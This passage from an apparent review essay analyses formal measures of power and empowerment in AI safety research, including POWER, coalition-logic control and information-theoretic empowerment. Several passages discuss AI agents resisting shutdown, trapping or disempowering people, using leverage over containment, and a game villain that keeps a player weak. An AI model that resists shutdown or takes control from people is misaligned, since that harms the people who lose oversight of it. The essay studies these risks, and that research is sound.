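Inclusion gives the right results for the toolmaker and the rival. Alone, the person can get outcome 1, outcome 2 or any lottery between them. The toolmaker's machine adds every other lottery over the four outcomes, and the rival leaves only the certainty of outcome 1. Inclusion needs no assumption about what the person is likely to want, because adding lotteries can't make anyone worse off and removing them can't make anyone better off. But the toolmaker's machine doesn't satisfy interiority. The person could already get outcome 1 for certain, so someone who wants outcome 1 most gains nothing from the machine.

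Relabelling outcomes allows comparisons between agents that control different things. An agent that can choose between outcomes 1 and 2 has as much power, in this sense, as one that can choose between outcomes 3 and 4. But with relabelling, an extra option may not make an agent more likely to choose the action that offers it, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped, the options for going down include the original option for going up and one more. Yet an agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and these preferences are equally likely.

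### Why no definition ranks every situation

Inclusion and interiority cannot rank most real choices, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents choose.

Here is the proof for four outcomes. In a veto situation, the agent rules out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In a boost situation, the agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost, so it chooses the boost. An agent that is easy to please values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1. It expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost, so it chooses the veto.

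A population can meet all of Tarsney's conditions whether almost all its agents are hard to please or almost all are easy to please. Any complete ranking must place the veto at least as high as the boost, or vice versa. Either way, one of these populations will mostly choose against the ranking.

POWER can rank every situation only because it assumes a particular distribution of goals. If an AI takes away people's veto over its plans and lets them boost one plan instead, their POWER stays at exactly 0.6 when rewards are independent and uniform. But if they mainly want to avoid a single disaster, POWER calculated for goals like theirs falls from 1 to 5/6. Anyone who uses POWER to check whether people are losing control therefore needs to know something about what those people want.

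### Absolute and near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks that the gaps in the ranking matter less if an AI has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation could be better for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small difference to expected utility. An AI with little influence might therefore make large sacrifices or take large risks for a chance at it. The theorems are much less predictive in a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing power means giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life.

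Even absolute power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Each friend can bring about any order, so by Tarsney's definition they all simultaneously have absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves the formal question open.

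These results come closest to describing people's loss of power when an AI has near-absolute power. If the outcomes include what happens to people, an AI that could bring about any outcome could also leave people with no options. Anything people could still do would depend on the AI's willingness to defer to them, as in the example of the friends and the pizza.

### From seeking power to taking it from people

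In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful, but only in the sense that free birthday candles are, and nobody expects a superintelligent AI to hoard those. Gallow adds that if power is relative to an agent's ends, we have no reason to think that an AI's power and humanity's are zero-sum.

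Tarsney replies that the theorems about lotteries are elementary but informative. They cover more specific goals, such as survival and gathering information, and they imply that an agent will accept a small enough risk to gain power in the sense of interiority. This seems to answer the charge of triviality, but it doesn't affect Gallow's point about zero-sum power, which is consistent with Tarsney's pizza example.

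An agent also may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take a long time and might fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that even a tendency to pursue power would not be enough for the argument for catastrophe, which requires AI systems that pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors. The theorems are about how many goals favour more power, so they don't show how much harm an agent would accept to get it.

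When Gallow models an agent with randomly selected desires, the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires and having more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards acquiring resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports Gallow's further argument that disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. This is a reason to keep people around, but an AI could do that while giving them very little say.

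Shutdown connects the theorems more directly to people's power. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent that cares about its long-run average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. A person who can leave an AI running or switch it off has two outcomes and a POWER of 2/3. If the AI disables the switch, the person's POWER falls to 1/2, though this loss concerns only one decision. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that resistance to shutdown matters mainly if the AI is already doing something that would disempower humanity, because the resistance explains why people couldn't stop the AI but not why the AI would do such a thing.

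The same paper uses a thought experiment to question whether the tendency to avoid shutdown is hard to fix. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, its possible futures contain copies of all the agent's other possible futures, so by the theorem most goals favour going there. If defenders of the theorem accept this, the danger has an easy remedy. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much alike. But such an agent might also see Dreamland as no different from shutdown, and then counting states would no longer show that agents avoid shutdown.

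Dreamland also shows that an AI's POWER has little to do with people. An agent with a thousand ways to count sheep, each with an independent uniform reward, has a POWER of 1000/1001. This is far more than the rival has, even though nobody has lost anything.

The most basic objection is to the counting itself. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make them a robber, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* denies that they could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of rearrangements of values that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more dangerous. Thorstad makes the related complaint that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and a theorem that counts all rearrangements equally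 assumes almost nothing about those choices.

Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The example of the old lady is also a weaker objection to Turner and Tadepalli's version, because that version concerns how a training process responds to different settings rather than how a finished agent might have had other values. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. These replies give the counting argument some weight if designers have poor control over the goals their systems end up with. How poor that control is is an empirical question that the theorems don't address.

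Better control of an AI might protect people even if it is imperfect. If the AI could gain the same three outcomes just as easily by making a tool for a person as by taking that person's resources, both options would add equally to its POWER. Even a slight concern for what the person can do would then lead it to make the tool. If taking the resources were easier, that concern would have to outweigh the advantage.

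## When one agent's gain in power is another's loss

POWER was easy to calculate for the toolmaker and the rival because the AI's later actions couldn't change what the person could reach. But people and AI systems usually keep affecting one another, so the best outcome each can achieve depends on how the others behave.

Stavrianos, who extended POWER to several agents under Turner's mentorship, gives the example of a team project in which each member has a goal for the finished work. A member gets the best result the project allows if the others do whatever that member asks, and the worst if the others sabotage the work. In most teams, people pursue their own goals, which partly agree, so the result lies in between.

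Each of these assumptions leads to a different measure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* assumes the worst case for a person with an AI adviser. Once the adviser has some influence, the futures the person can bring about depend on the adviser's messages, so the paper counts only those the person can guarantee whatever the messages are. This measure is cautious, but it gives a helpful adviser the same score as a hostile one with the same influence.

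Assuming that everyone acts as well as they can may seem more natural, but it doesn't always determine how much reward a person can get. In game theory this assumption usually means a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own, and a game can have several. Suppose a person and a delivery robot meet at opposite ends of a narrow bridge. Whoever crosses first gets a reward of 1 and whoever waits gets 1/2, but both get 0 if both go or both wait. In one equilibrium the person goes first, and in another the robot does. In a third, each goes with probability 2/3 and has an expected reward of 1/3. The most the person can get is therefore 1, 1/2 or 1/3, depending on the equilibrium.

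### POWER given what the others do

Stavrianos's solution is to specify every player's strategy and then ask how well each player could do by changing only their own. The setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player privately receives a type (here, a goal). Everyone knows how likely the different types are, but not which type another player has. The players then choose their actions independently. A strategy gives an action, or a mix of actions, for each type the player might have.

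Let σ be the strategies of all the players, and σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except player i. Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that player i expects from the action aᵢ if their type is tᵢ. Then

POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)],

where max selects the best action for each type and E averages over the types.

This is still the best achievable reward, averaged over many goals, but it doesn't depend on player i's own strategy. Players who blunder lose reward but not POWER, because they could have played better. Their POWER changes only when the other players' strategies change, as with the door that opens only if the person on the other side lets go.

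Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to c, their POWERs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium.

1. Take any player with any type. The best action earns at least as much as whatever the player's strategy does.
2. Averaged over types, the player's POWER is therefore at least as large as the reward they actually expect.
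3. Adding up over the players, total POWER is at least as large as the total expected reward, which is c.
4. The two totals are equal only if no player of any type could do better by changing their action, and this is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Total POWER exceeds c by the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a better strategy while the others kept theirs.

In matching pennies, for example, a person and an AI each show one side of a coin. The person wins 1 from the AI if the sides match, and the AI wins 1 from the person if they differ, so c is 0.

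| Strategies | Person's POWER | AI's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The person always shows heads, and the AI tosses its coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both toss their coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the person wins every round, but the AI still has a POWER of 1 because it could win every round by showing tails. In the last row, each side wins half the time whatever it does, and these strategies are the game's only equilibrium. If the AI shows heads with probability q, the person's POWER is |2q − 1|, so an AI that shows heads three times in four leaves the person with a POWER of 0.5.

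Total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly. Stavrianos's explanation is that a player who improves gives the others fewer mistakes to exploit. In a chess game between two beginners, either side could win easily by playing the best strategy, so both have the power to win, though they can't both do it. If only the AI improves, the person's POWER can fall from 1 to 0 while the AI's stays at 1, as the second row of the table shows.

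The theorem is less informative about skilled players than it first appears. The first two steps of the proof hold in any game, so at any equilibrium a player's POWER is the reward they expect to get. For a constant-sum game in equilibrium, the theorem therefore reduces to the fact that shares of a fixed total add up to that total. It adds something only when a player is making mistakes. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) suggests separating power from expected reward by treating power as a property of how equilibria depend on the players' preferences. Payoffs alone don't capture this, because we would also need to know how the outcome would have changed if a player had wanted something else.

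### What makes power scarce

Power is scarce in the theorem because the players' rewards are opposed and both play well. Neither condition is enough alone. Rewards are opposed in matching pennies, yet total POWER is 2 when both players always show heads. If the rules are changed so that both players win 1 when the coins match, and both always show heads, neither could do better, and each has a POWER of 1 without reducing the other's.

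Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of the most each could get, but this can't be true of every equilibrium. Suppose two friends each get 2 if they meet in the park, 1 if they meet in the café and 0 if they miss each other. If both go to the café, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1, although each could get 2 in the park. People with shared goals have no conflict, but they may still need to coordinate before they can use the power they have together.

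Most goals are neither identical nor completely opposed. In a follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), Stavrianos looks for a measure of where a game lies between these extremes. One candidate is the highest total reward the players could reach together minus the sum of each player's highest possible reward, even if those rewards come from different outcomes. This is 0 − 2 = −2 for matching pennies and 0 for any game with identical rewards. But a very unlikely outcome that is hugely valuable to one player, such as winning a lottery, can change the value drastically. Stavrianos also had no result connecting this measure to the scarcity of POWER.

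In the five test cases, the person's goals and the AI's goals are about different things, so the theorem doesn't apply. Before the AI gains power, the two POWERs add up to about 1.17. With the toolmaker, the total rises to 1.6. With the rival, it rises to 1.3, because the AI gains 0.3 and the person loses only about 0.17. Total POWER can therefore rise even when the person loses some, so we have to look at each party's POWER separately.

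### Experiments with unrelated goals

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) and an earlier post in the same series study goals between the two extremes by simulating a person and an AI on gridworlds, small boards on which agents move one cell at a time or stay put. The smallest board for two agents is three cells by three. The agents can share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states.

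Harris and Suo first gave each agent a goal by assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every joint state. The person then learned the best policy for their goal while the AI moved at random, as if it were part of nature. Next, they froze the person's policy and trained the AI to pursue its own goal as well as it could against that policy. Finally, they calculated how much future reward each agent could expect from each state, rescaled it as in the original definition of POWER, and averaged over many pairs of goals. They chose this order because they expect powerful AI systems to learn so much faster than people that people's behavior would seem fixed by comparison.

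Harris and Suo measure the person's POWER differently from Stavrianos. In their method, the person keeps using a policy learned before the AI was trained, even if a better one is now available. In matching pennies, a person who practised against a random opponent might settle on always showing heads, since every strategy does equally well. The trained AI would then always show tails. By Harris and Suo's method the person scores −1, the reward they actually get, but by Stavrianos's definition the person's POWER is 1, because they could win every round by switching to tails. Neither number seems quite right, because the first leaves out an ability the person has and the second relies on the assumption that the AI wouldn't respond if they used it.

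Harris and Suo then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states. The correlation is 1 if one agent's POWER rises linearly with the other's, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if one agent's POWER falls linearly as the other's rises. When the agents always had identical goals, the correlation was necessarily 1, because both received the same reward at every step.

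When the goals were independent, the correlation was about −0.5. The person had the most POWER when they were in the centre, with many cells close by, and the AI was in a corner. Wherever the person was, they had less POWER when the AI was in the centre. The AI's POWER barely depended on where the person was, apparently because it could exploit the person's frozen policy from almost anywhere. Harris and Suo call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default, meaning that the agents value opposite situations even though their goals are unrelated.

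Harris and Suo also tried goals that partly agreed, giving the agents identical goals with some probability and independent goals otherwise. This probability was also the correlation between the agents' goals, and it had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between their POWERs rose to 0. The threshold depends on this way of mixing goals, so we can infer little from it about how similar a real AI's goals would have to be to ours. Harris and Suo also warn against using such correlations to judge alignment outside these examples. An AI's goals could correlate well with a person's overall even if the outcome the AI likes best is one of the worst for the person.

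The negative correlation is more surprising than it would be if the agents could block each other, because they can pass through each other. They affect each other only because rewards depend on both positions, so when the AI moves, the person faces a different set of rewards even if the person hasn't moved. If each agent cared only about its own cell, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation over the 81 states would be exactly 0. Although the goals are statistically independent, each agent has preferences about what the other does. People and AI systems sharing a planet might well be in this situation, but an AI interested only in its own small domain would not.

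A correlation also doesn't measure how much anyone loses. It would be the same whether moving the AI to the centre reduced the person's POWER by a tenth or by a thousandth, as long as the pattern across states stayed the same.

### When handing over control counts as a gain

When the person and the AI had identical goals, the person's POWER was 0.9139 with the person in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.9206 with their positions swapped. The person did slightly better when the AI had the position with the most options, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use POWER to detect disempowerment.

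This is because the AI has adapted to the person's policy, while the person's policy dates from when the AI moved at random. Since both want the same thing, an extra option is worth more to the person when the better-adapted agent has it. Harris and Suo describe the person as trusting the AI to look after the person's interests better than the person could.

The difference is less than 1 per cent, but the same reasoning could justify much larger transfers of control. Suppose a town's residents let an AI with exactly their goals take over the council's budget, planning and hiring. If the AI gets better results, the residents gain POWER by this measure, even if they no longer decide anything. Averaging over many possible goals doesn't fix this, because the calculation always gives the AI the same goal as the person. The measure therefore can't show what would happen if the person's goals changed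 and the AI's did not, or how far the person depends on the AI's continued goodwill.

One might reply that the residents really are more powerful, as Abizadeh's godfather is powerful because his henchmen supply what he wants before he asks. This seems more plausible if the AI would follow any change in their wishes than if its goals happen to match theirs today. In the second case the residents are lucky, in Barry's sense, and the measure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

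### Getting in each other's way

Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 joint states. They then added a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, which reduced the joint states to 930 and allowed one agent to block the other's path.

| Discount factor | Correlation when agents can overlap | Correlation when they cannot |
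|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the conflict was milder when they could block each other, because both then had more POWER if they kept their distance. In one pair of states, the person is in the same cell while the AI is either next to them in a corridor or elsewhere at a junction. When the agents could share a cell, the person had more POWER with the AI next to them (0.680) than with it at the junction (0.653), because the AI had fewer options in the corridor. When they couldn't share a cell, the person had less POWER with the AI next to them (0.640) than with it at the junction (0.651), because the AI was in the way. The AI also had less POWER when the person was next to it.

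For far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. The AI had the most POWER when the person was inside a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and the AI was close enough to shut them in but hadn't yet done so, because standing at the corridor's mouth limits the AI's own movements. The person had unusually little POWER in those states. The AI gained no visible advantage from being able to trap the person until Harris and Suo raised the discount factor above about 0.9, when signs of one appeared quite suddenly.

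When the agents could overlap, the correlation between their POWER was less negative for far-sighted agents than for short-sighted ones. Harris's experiments with one agent had suggested that far-sighted agents might compete more, since they would value the same few places. In those experiments, a short-sighted agent had similar POWER at all the junctions of the maze, while a far-sighted agent's POWER was concentrated in a few central cells. But valuing the same cells creates less conflict when both agents can occupy a cell at once.

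Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation, and they reported only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They drew rewards evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real rewards are often sparse, with a few outcomes mattering far more than the rest. The AI's behaviour while the person was learning also made a fairly strong difference in early tests, where the person's policy tended to be easier to exploit later if the AI had followed a fixed routine instead of moving at random. Real people would also notice an AI blocking their way and try something else, but the simulated person's frozen policy prevents this. The experiments show that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict over power, but not how common this would be.

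### If one agent can force every outcome

In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza each have absolute power over the order, because the others would go along with any suggestion. They can all have this power only because the definition takes the others' willingness to defer as given, much as Stavrianos takes the other players' strategies as given. Tarsney observes that if people won't defer, one person can have the power to get what they want only if others lack the power to prevent it.

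*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) defines power more strictly, using coalition logic, which describes what groups of agents can guarantee. An agent can force a result if it has a strategy that brings the result about whatever everyone else does. Under the paper's definition of power, if one agent has absolute power, no other agent has any.

To see why, suppose an AI can force each of the four outcomes in a person's life. The person then can't force the result to be outcome 1 or outcome 2, because the AI has a strategy that produces outcome 3 whatever the person does. The same argument applies to anything else that would rule out at least one outcome, since the AI can force an outcome that the person is trying to rule out. The person can therefore force only that one of the four outcomes will happen, which was certain anyway.

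The argument also covers an AI whose power is nearly absolute. Suppose it can produce any outcome it chooses with a probability of at least 0.99, whatever the person does. The person then can't guarantee more than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding any particular outcome. This limit holds whatever the AI's goals are. The AI might always do as the person asks, but the person couldn't guarantee that it would.

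By this standard, at most one of the friends could have absolute power over the pizza. If one friend could force any order, another who insisted on anchovies would get them only if the first allowed it. Two agents can't both have complete control over the same question, but they can each have complete control over different ones. The toolmaker's machine, for example, lets the person force any of the four outcomes in their own affairs, so the AI can't force any of them, but the AI still fully controls how it runs its computers.

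Wang distinguishes four positions an agent can have on a yes-or-no question: it can force either answer, only yes, only no, or neither. A member of a board that requires unanimous consent can force a motion to fail but not to pass. Someone who can trigger an emergency shutdown, but can't stop others from triggering one, can force only a yes. Wang applies the distinction to AI containment. An AI that can't force a breach may still be able to guarantee that no breach happens, and could use this as leverage. Wang therefore suggests that a secure design might require that the AI can force neither answer.

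By the theorem, if one agent can force either answer, the others can force neither. The converse doesn't hold, because an agent can be unable to force either answer without anyone else having control. In matching pennies, for example, neither player can guarantee a match or a mismatch. Suppose a person could turn the heating on or off with a thermostat, and a new system now turns it on only when the person's setting matches one that an AI chooses independently. The person can no longer guarantee that the heating will be on, or that it will be off, and neither can the AI, so the person has lost control that nobody else has gained.

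## Human empowerment as information flow from actions to outcomes

Suppose the AI in the thermostat example chooses its setting by tossing a fair coin. The heating then comes on half the time whichever setting the person picks, so nobody could work out the person's choice by touching the radiator, as they always could with the old thermostat. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure of this kind of difference and called it empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes the aim as unifying drives as different as keeping a healthy blood sugar level, accumulating money and becoming the leader of a gang, since all of them help to maintain an agent's ability to act.

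Let A be the person's action, or a planned sequence of actions, and let S′ be the state of the world afterwards. The person's empowerment in the present state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum is over every possible way of mixing the available actions. Engineers call this a channel capacity. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information that the line could carry, and a person's empowerment is the most information that their actions could carry into the future.

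The calculation is short when each of k actions is certain to lead to a different outcome:

1. The mutual information is H(S′) − H(S′|A).
2. Knowing the action removes all doubt about the outcome, so H(S′|A) = 0.
3. This leaves H(S′), which is largest when the k outcomes are equally likely, and is then log₂ k.

The person in the test cases can bring about two outcomes alone, so their empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The toolmaker's machine raises it to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the rival lowers it to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The AI's empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits in both cases.

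POWER passes the same two tests, but it gives an agent with no choice a score of 1/2, while empowerment gives 0 because it doesn't count good outcomes that come from luck. Empowerment is also 0 for a person with ten buttons if they all do the same thing or each produce a random result. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than of reward. A menu of a million dishes scores about 20 bits, even if it is too long for anyone to read in full.

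The person with the toolmaker's machine has 2 bits of empowerment even if nobody explains the buttons. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on how the world responds, from subjective empowerment, which depends on how the agent believes it responds. A person who thinks every button is equally likely to produce any of the four outcomes has 2 bits of objective empowerment through the machine and 0 bits of subjective empowerment. Subjective empowerment can also exceed objective empowerment, as when someone presses the button at a pedestrian crossing without knowing that it is disconnected.

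### What people could do and what they do

The maximum in the formula need not describe how anyone behaves. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment* (2013), stress that even an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't act according to the mix of actions that achieves that maximum. Such an agent might like to stand at the edge of a cliff, where it could jump, without ever jumping.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replace this hypothetical behaviour with the person's actual policy and call the result effective empowerment. They pick a future state at random, favouring the near future, and measure how much information the person's current action carries about it. They then add up these amounts over time, discounting later ones.

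Capacity and effective empowerment can differ greatly. Suppose a person with the toolmaker's machine wants outcome 1 seven times in ten and each of the others one time in ten. The capacity is still 2 bits, but the effective empowerment is only about 1.36 bits. If the person always wants outcome 1, the capacity is still 2 bits and the effective empowerment is 0.

In the table below, the person is equally likely to want any of the four outcomes, except after meeting the persuader. When they can't have what they want, they choose at random.

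| Case | Capacity (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | 1 |
| Toolmaker | 2 | 2 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 |
| Gatekeeper | 1 | 1 |
| Persuader | 2 | 0 |
| Guardian that complies | 2 | 2 |
| Guardian that refuses | 0 | 0 |

Effective empowerment distinguishes the persuader from the toolmaker, which capacity does not. But it would also be 0 for someone who had already decided, before meeting any AI, that outcome 1 was best. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that pursuing a goal and maximising information are opposite activities, because maximising information requires randomness and pursuing a goal usually doesn't. Someone who presses the machine's buttons at random scores 2 bits, while someone who knows what they want and always gets it scores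 0. A fall in effective empowerment is therefore weak evidence that someone has lost power.

### Which way the information flows

Salge and Polani consider a robot that shares its surroundings with a person, and define three types of empowerment, each on a different channel. For human empowerment, the channel runs from the person's actions to what the person later senses. For robot empowerment, it runs from the robot's actions to what the robot later senses. For human-to-robot transfer empowerment, it runs from the person's actions to what the robot later senses. They propose that the robot should choose actions that raise all three types of empowerment.

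They intend this as a rough substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. Asimov's laws depend on words such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. A robot that uses the three channels doesn't need language, but it does need a model of what people can do and perceive.

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way. A robot can safely block the beam with its body. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and the person is close enough to walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person, because the robot gets in the way.

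Another simulation shows how the channels can conflict. The robot shuts down whenever it is within a certain distance of the person. Its own empowerment is 0 inside that distance, so if it maximised only its own empowerment, it would keep away from people. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment is highest in a ring around the person at about the shutdown distance, where the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it or let it carry on by stepping back. Maximising transfer empowerment therefore leads the robot to places where the person can switch it off.

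The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable, here the robot's position, is limited, and an agent with full control leaves the other with none. This agrees with Wang's theorem about absolute power, though Wang starts from what agents can guarantee rather than information.

The direction of the channel matters because either party can influence the other. Suppose a robot goes to whichever of four rooms a person points at. Then 2 bits of information flow from the person's gestures to the robot's position, and none flow from the robot's actions to the person's position. If the robot instead carries the person to whichever room it chooses, the numbers are reversed. A measure of the total information passing between them would give 2 bits in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish a person controlling a robot from a robot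 controlling a person.

Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction for this reason. A robot can strengthen that channel by responding consistently to people's movements, so that they learn to direct it by gesture. A robot that maximised the channel in the other direction would have an incentive to take control away from people. But the human-to-robot channel requires only consistency, so a robot that always goes left when someone waves it to the right scores as well as one that goes right.

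Combining the three quantities is harder than defining them. If human empowerment had strict priority, the other two would hardly ever affect the robot's choices, because the robot could nearly always find some tiny way to improve it. Salge and Polani give the example of a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Most people would accept the scratch. Salge and Polani suggest that considering human empowerment alone might lead the robot to the same choice if it looked far enough ahead, since people would have fewer options without robots. They conjecture that robot empowerment and transfer empowerment are short-term proxies for long-term human empowerment.

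If that is right, the robot doesn't need a separate drive to preserve itself. But the same reasoning would justify a robot in resisting shutdown whenever it predicted that people would need it later, and the person trying to shut it down might be unable to check that prediction.

The results also depend on what the designers let each agent sense. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the formula as a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state that count. If a model of a person includes only their location, a robot will protect only their freedom to move. If the person and the robot both sense everything, human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment are equal, because both measure information flow from the person's actions to the whole world.

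### A companion and a villain

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used a similar combination to control a character in a simple dungeon game. The character looks two moves ahead and chooses the action that gives the highest expected value of

0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.2 × its own empowerment + 0.3 × its influence on the player.

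The influence term measures how much the character's actions affect what the player senses. Salge and Polani later advised against measuring influence in this direction. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton included the term to keep the character near the player. Without it, the character wouldn't follow the player down a narrow corridor, where it had few options of its own.

The character behaved like a companion, although nobody had programmed it to help. It killed an enemy that was about to shoot the player and avoided blocking the player's way. When enemies threatened both of them, the character saved itself first and then rescued the player if the player could survive a hit, but sacrificed itself if the player was one hit from death.

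The character also tended to run away from the player. It assumed that the player was equally likely to take any available action, including shooting it, so its own empowerment was lower in the player's line of fire. Valuing its own empowerment thus gave the AI a reason to treat the person it was helping as a threat. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by having the character ignore any player action that would probably reduce its own empowerment to zero.

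*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) gives a negative weight to the player's empowerment (−0.5) and positive weights to the non-player character's own empowerment (0.5) and its influence on the player (0.1). The character hunted the player, pushed them into lava and blocked their way out. When the researchers gave it the ability to heal, it still pushed the player into the lava but healed them whenever they were close to death, which kept them too weak to escape but healthy enough for it to control. When the researchers reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment, it let the player die.

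Both versions give positive weight to influence on the player, but the companion and the villain differ in the sign of the weight on the player's own empowerment. The villain's healing shows why an observer couldn't reliably tell them apart by individual acts. The researchers tested only a handful of scenarios, described the results rather than scoring them, and controlled the player themselves in the 2018 experiments.

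### From counting choices to training assistants

Calculating a channel capacity requires considering every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. People who wanted to train AI assistants therefore used substitutes for channel capacity.

In 2020, Du and colleagues proposed AvE, a method that adds human empowerment to an assistant's reward. As Myers and colleagues describe it, AvE repeatedly simulates a person moving at random and measures how widely the end points vary. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) treated altruism as preserving another agent's choices, which they also measured by the diversity of states that agent could reach. Both proxies capture the idea of keeping options open, but they measure variety rather than control. A person on an icy slope who slides somewhere different each time would have varied end points but almost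 no empowerment, because their actions barely affect where they end up.

Myers and colleagues instead estimate effective empowerment directly, so the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Their program makes two predictions about the future, one that uses the person's latest action and one that doesn't. The assistant receives a reward when the first prediction gives a higher probability to what later happens, because this means the person's action made a difference.

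Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment E and the reward J that people obtain on average across many possible goals:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where β measures how reliably people choose better actions over worse ones, and e ≈ 2.718. Effective empowerment can therefore be high only if average reward is high too. The proof assumes that people tend to choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes, that they can eventually reach every state, and that the calculation looks far enough ahead. It also assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states, so that no part of the world is more likely to matter to people than any other. This last assumption is hard to accept outside a simple model, because people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust is.

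In one test, a simulated person had to reach a goal on a grid, and the assistant could move obstacles. With two obstacles, the new method eventually did about as well as AvE. With more obstacles, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested the method in three kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated person trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average rewards.

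| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' method | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant waited to see what the person would do. The person put an onion in an empty pot while another pot was nearly full, and the assistant then added an onion to the pot the person had chosen. Filling the nearly full pot might have produced a meal sooner.

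Myers and colleagues didn't test the method on real people. They warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might find ways to earn reward without helping. They also warn that anyone could reverse the reward's sign and train an AI to disempower a political opponent. Their method empowers one person, possibly at other people's expense.

### An assistant that knows when to stop

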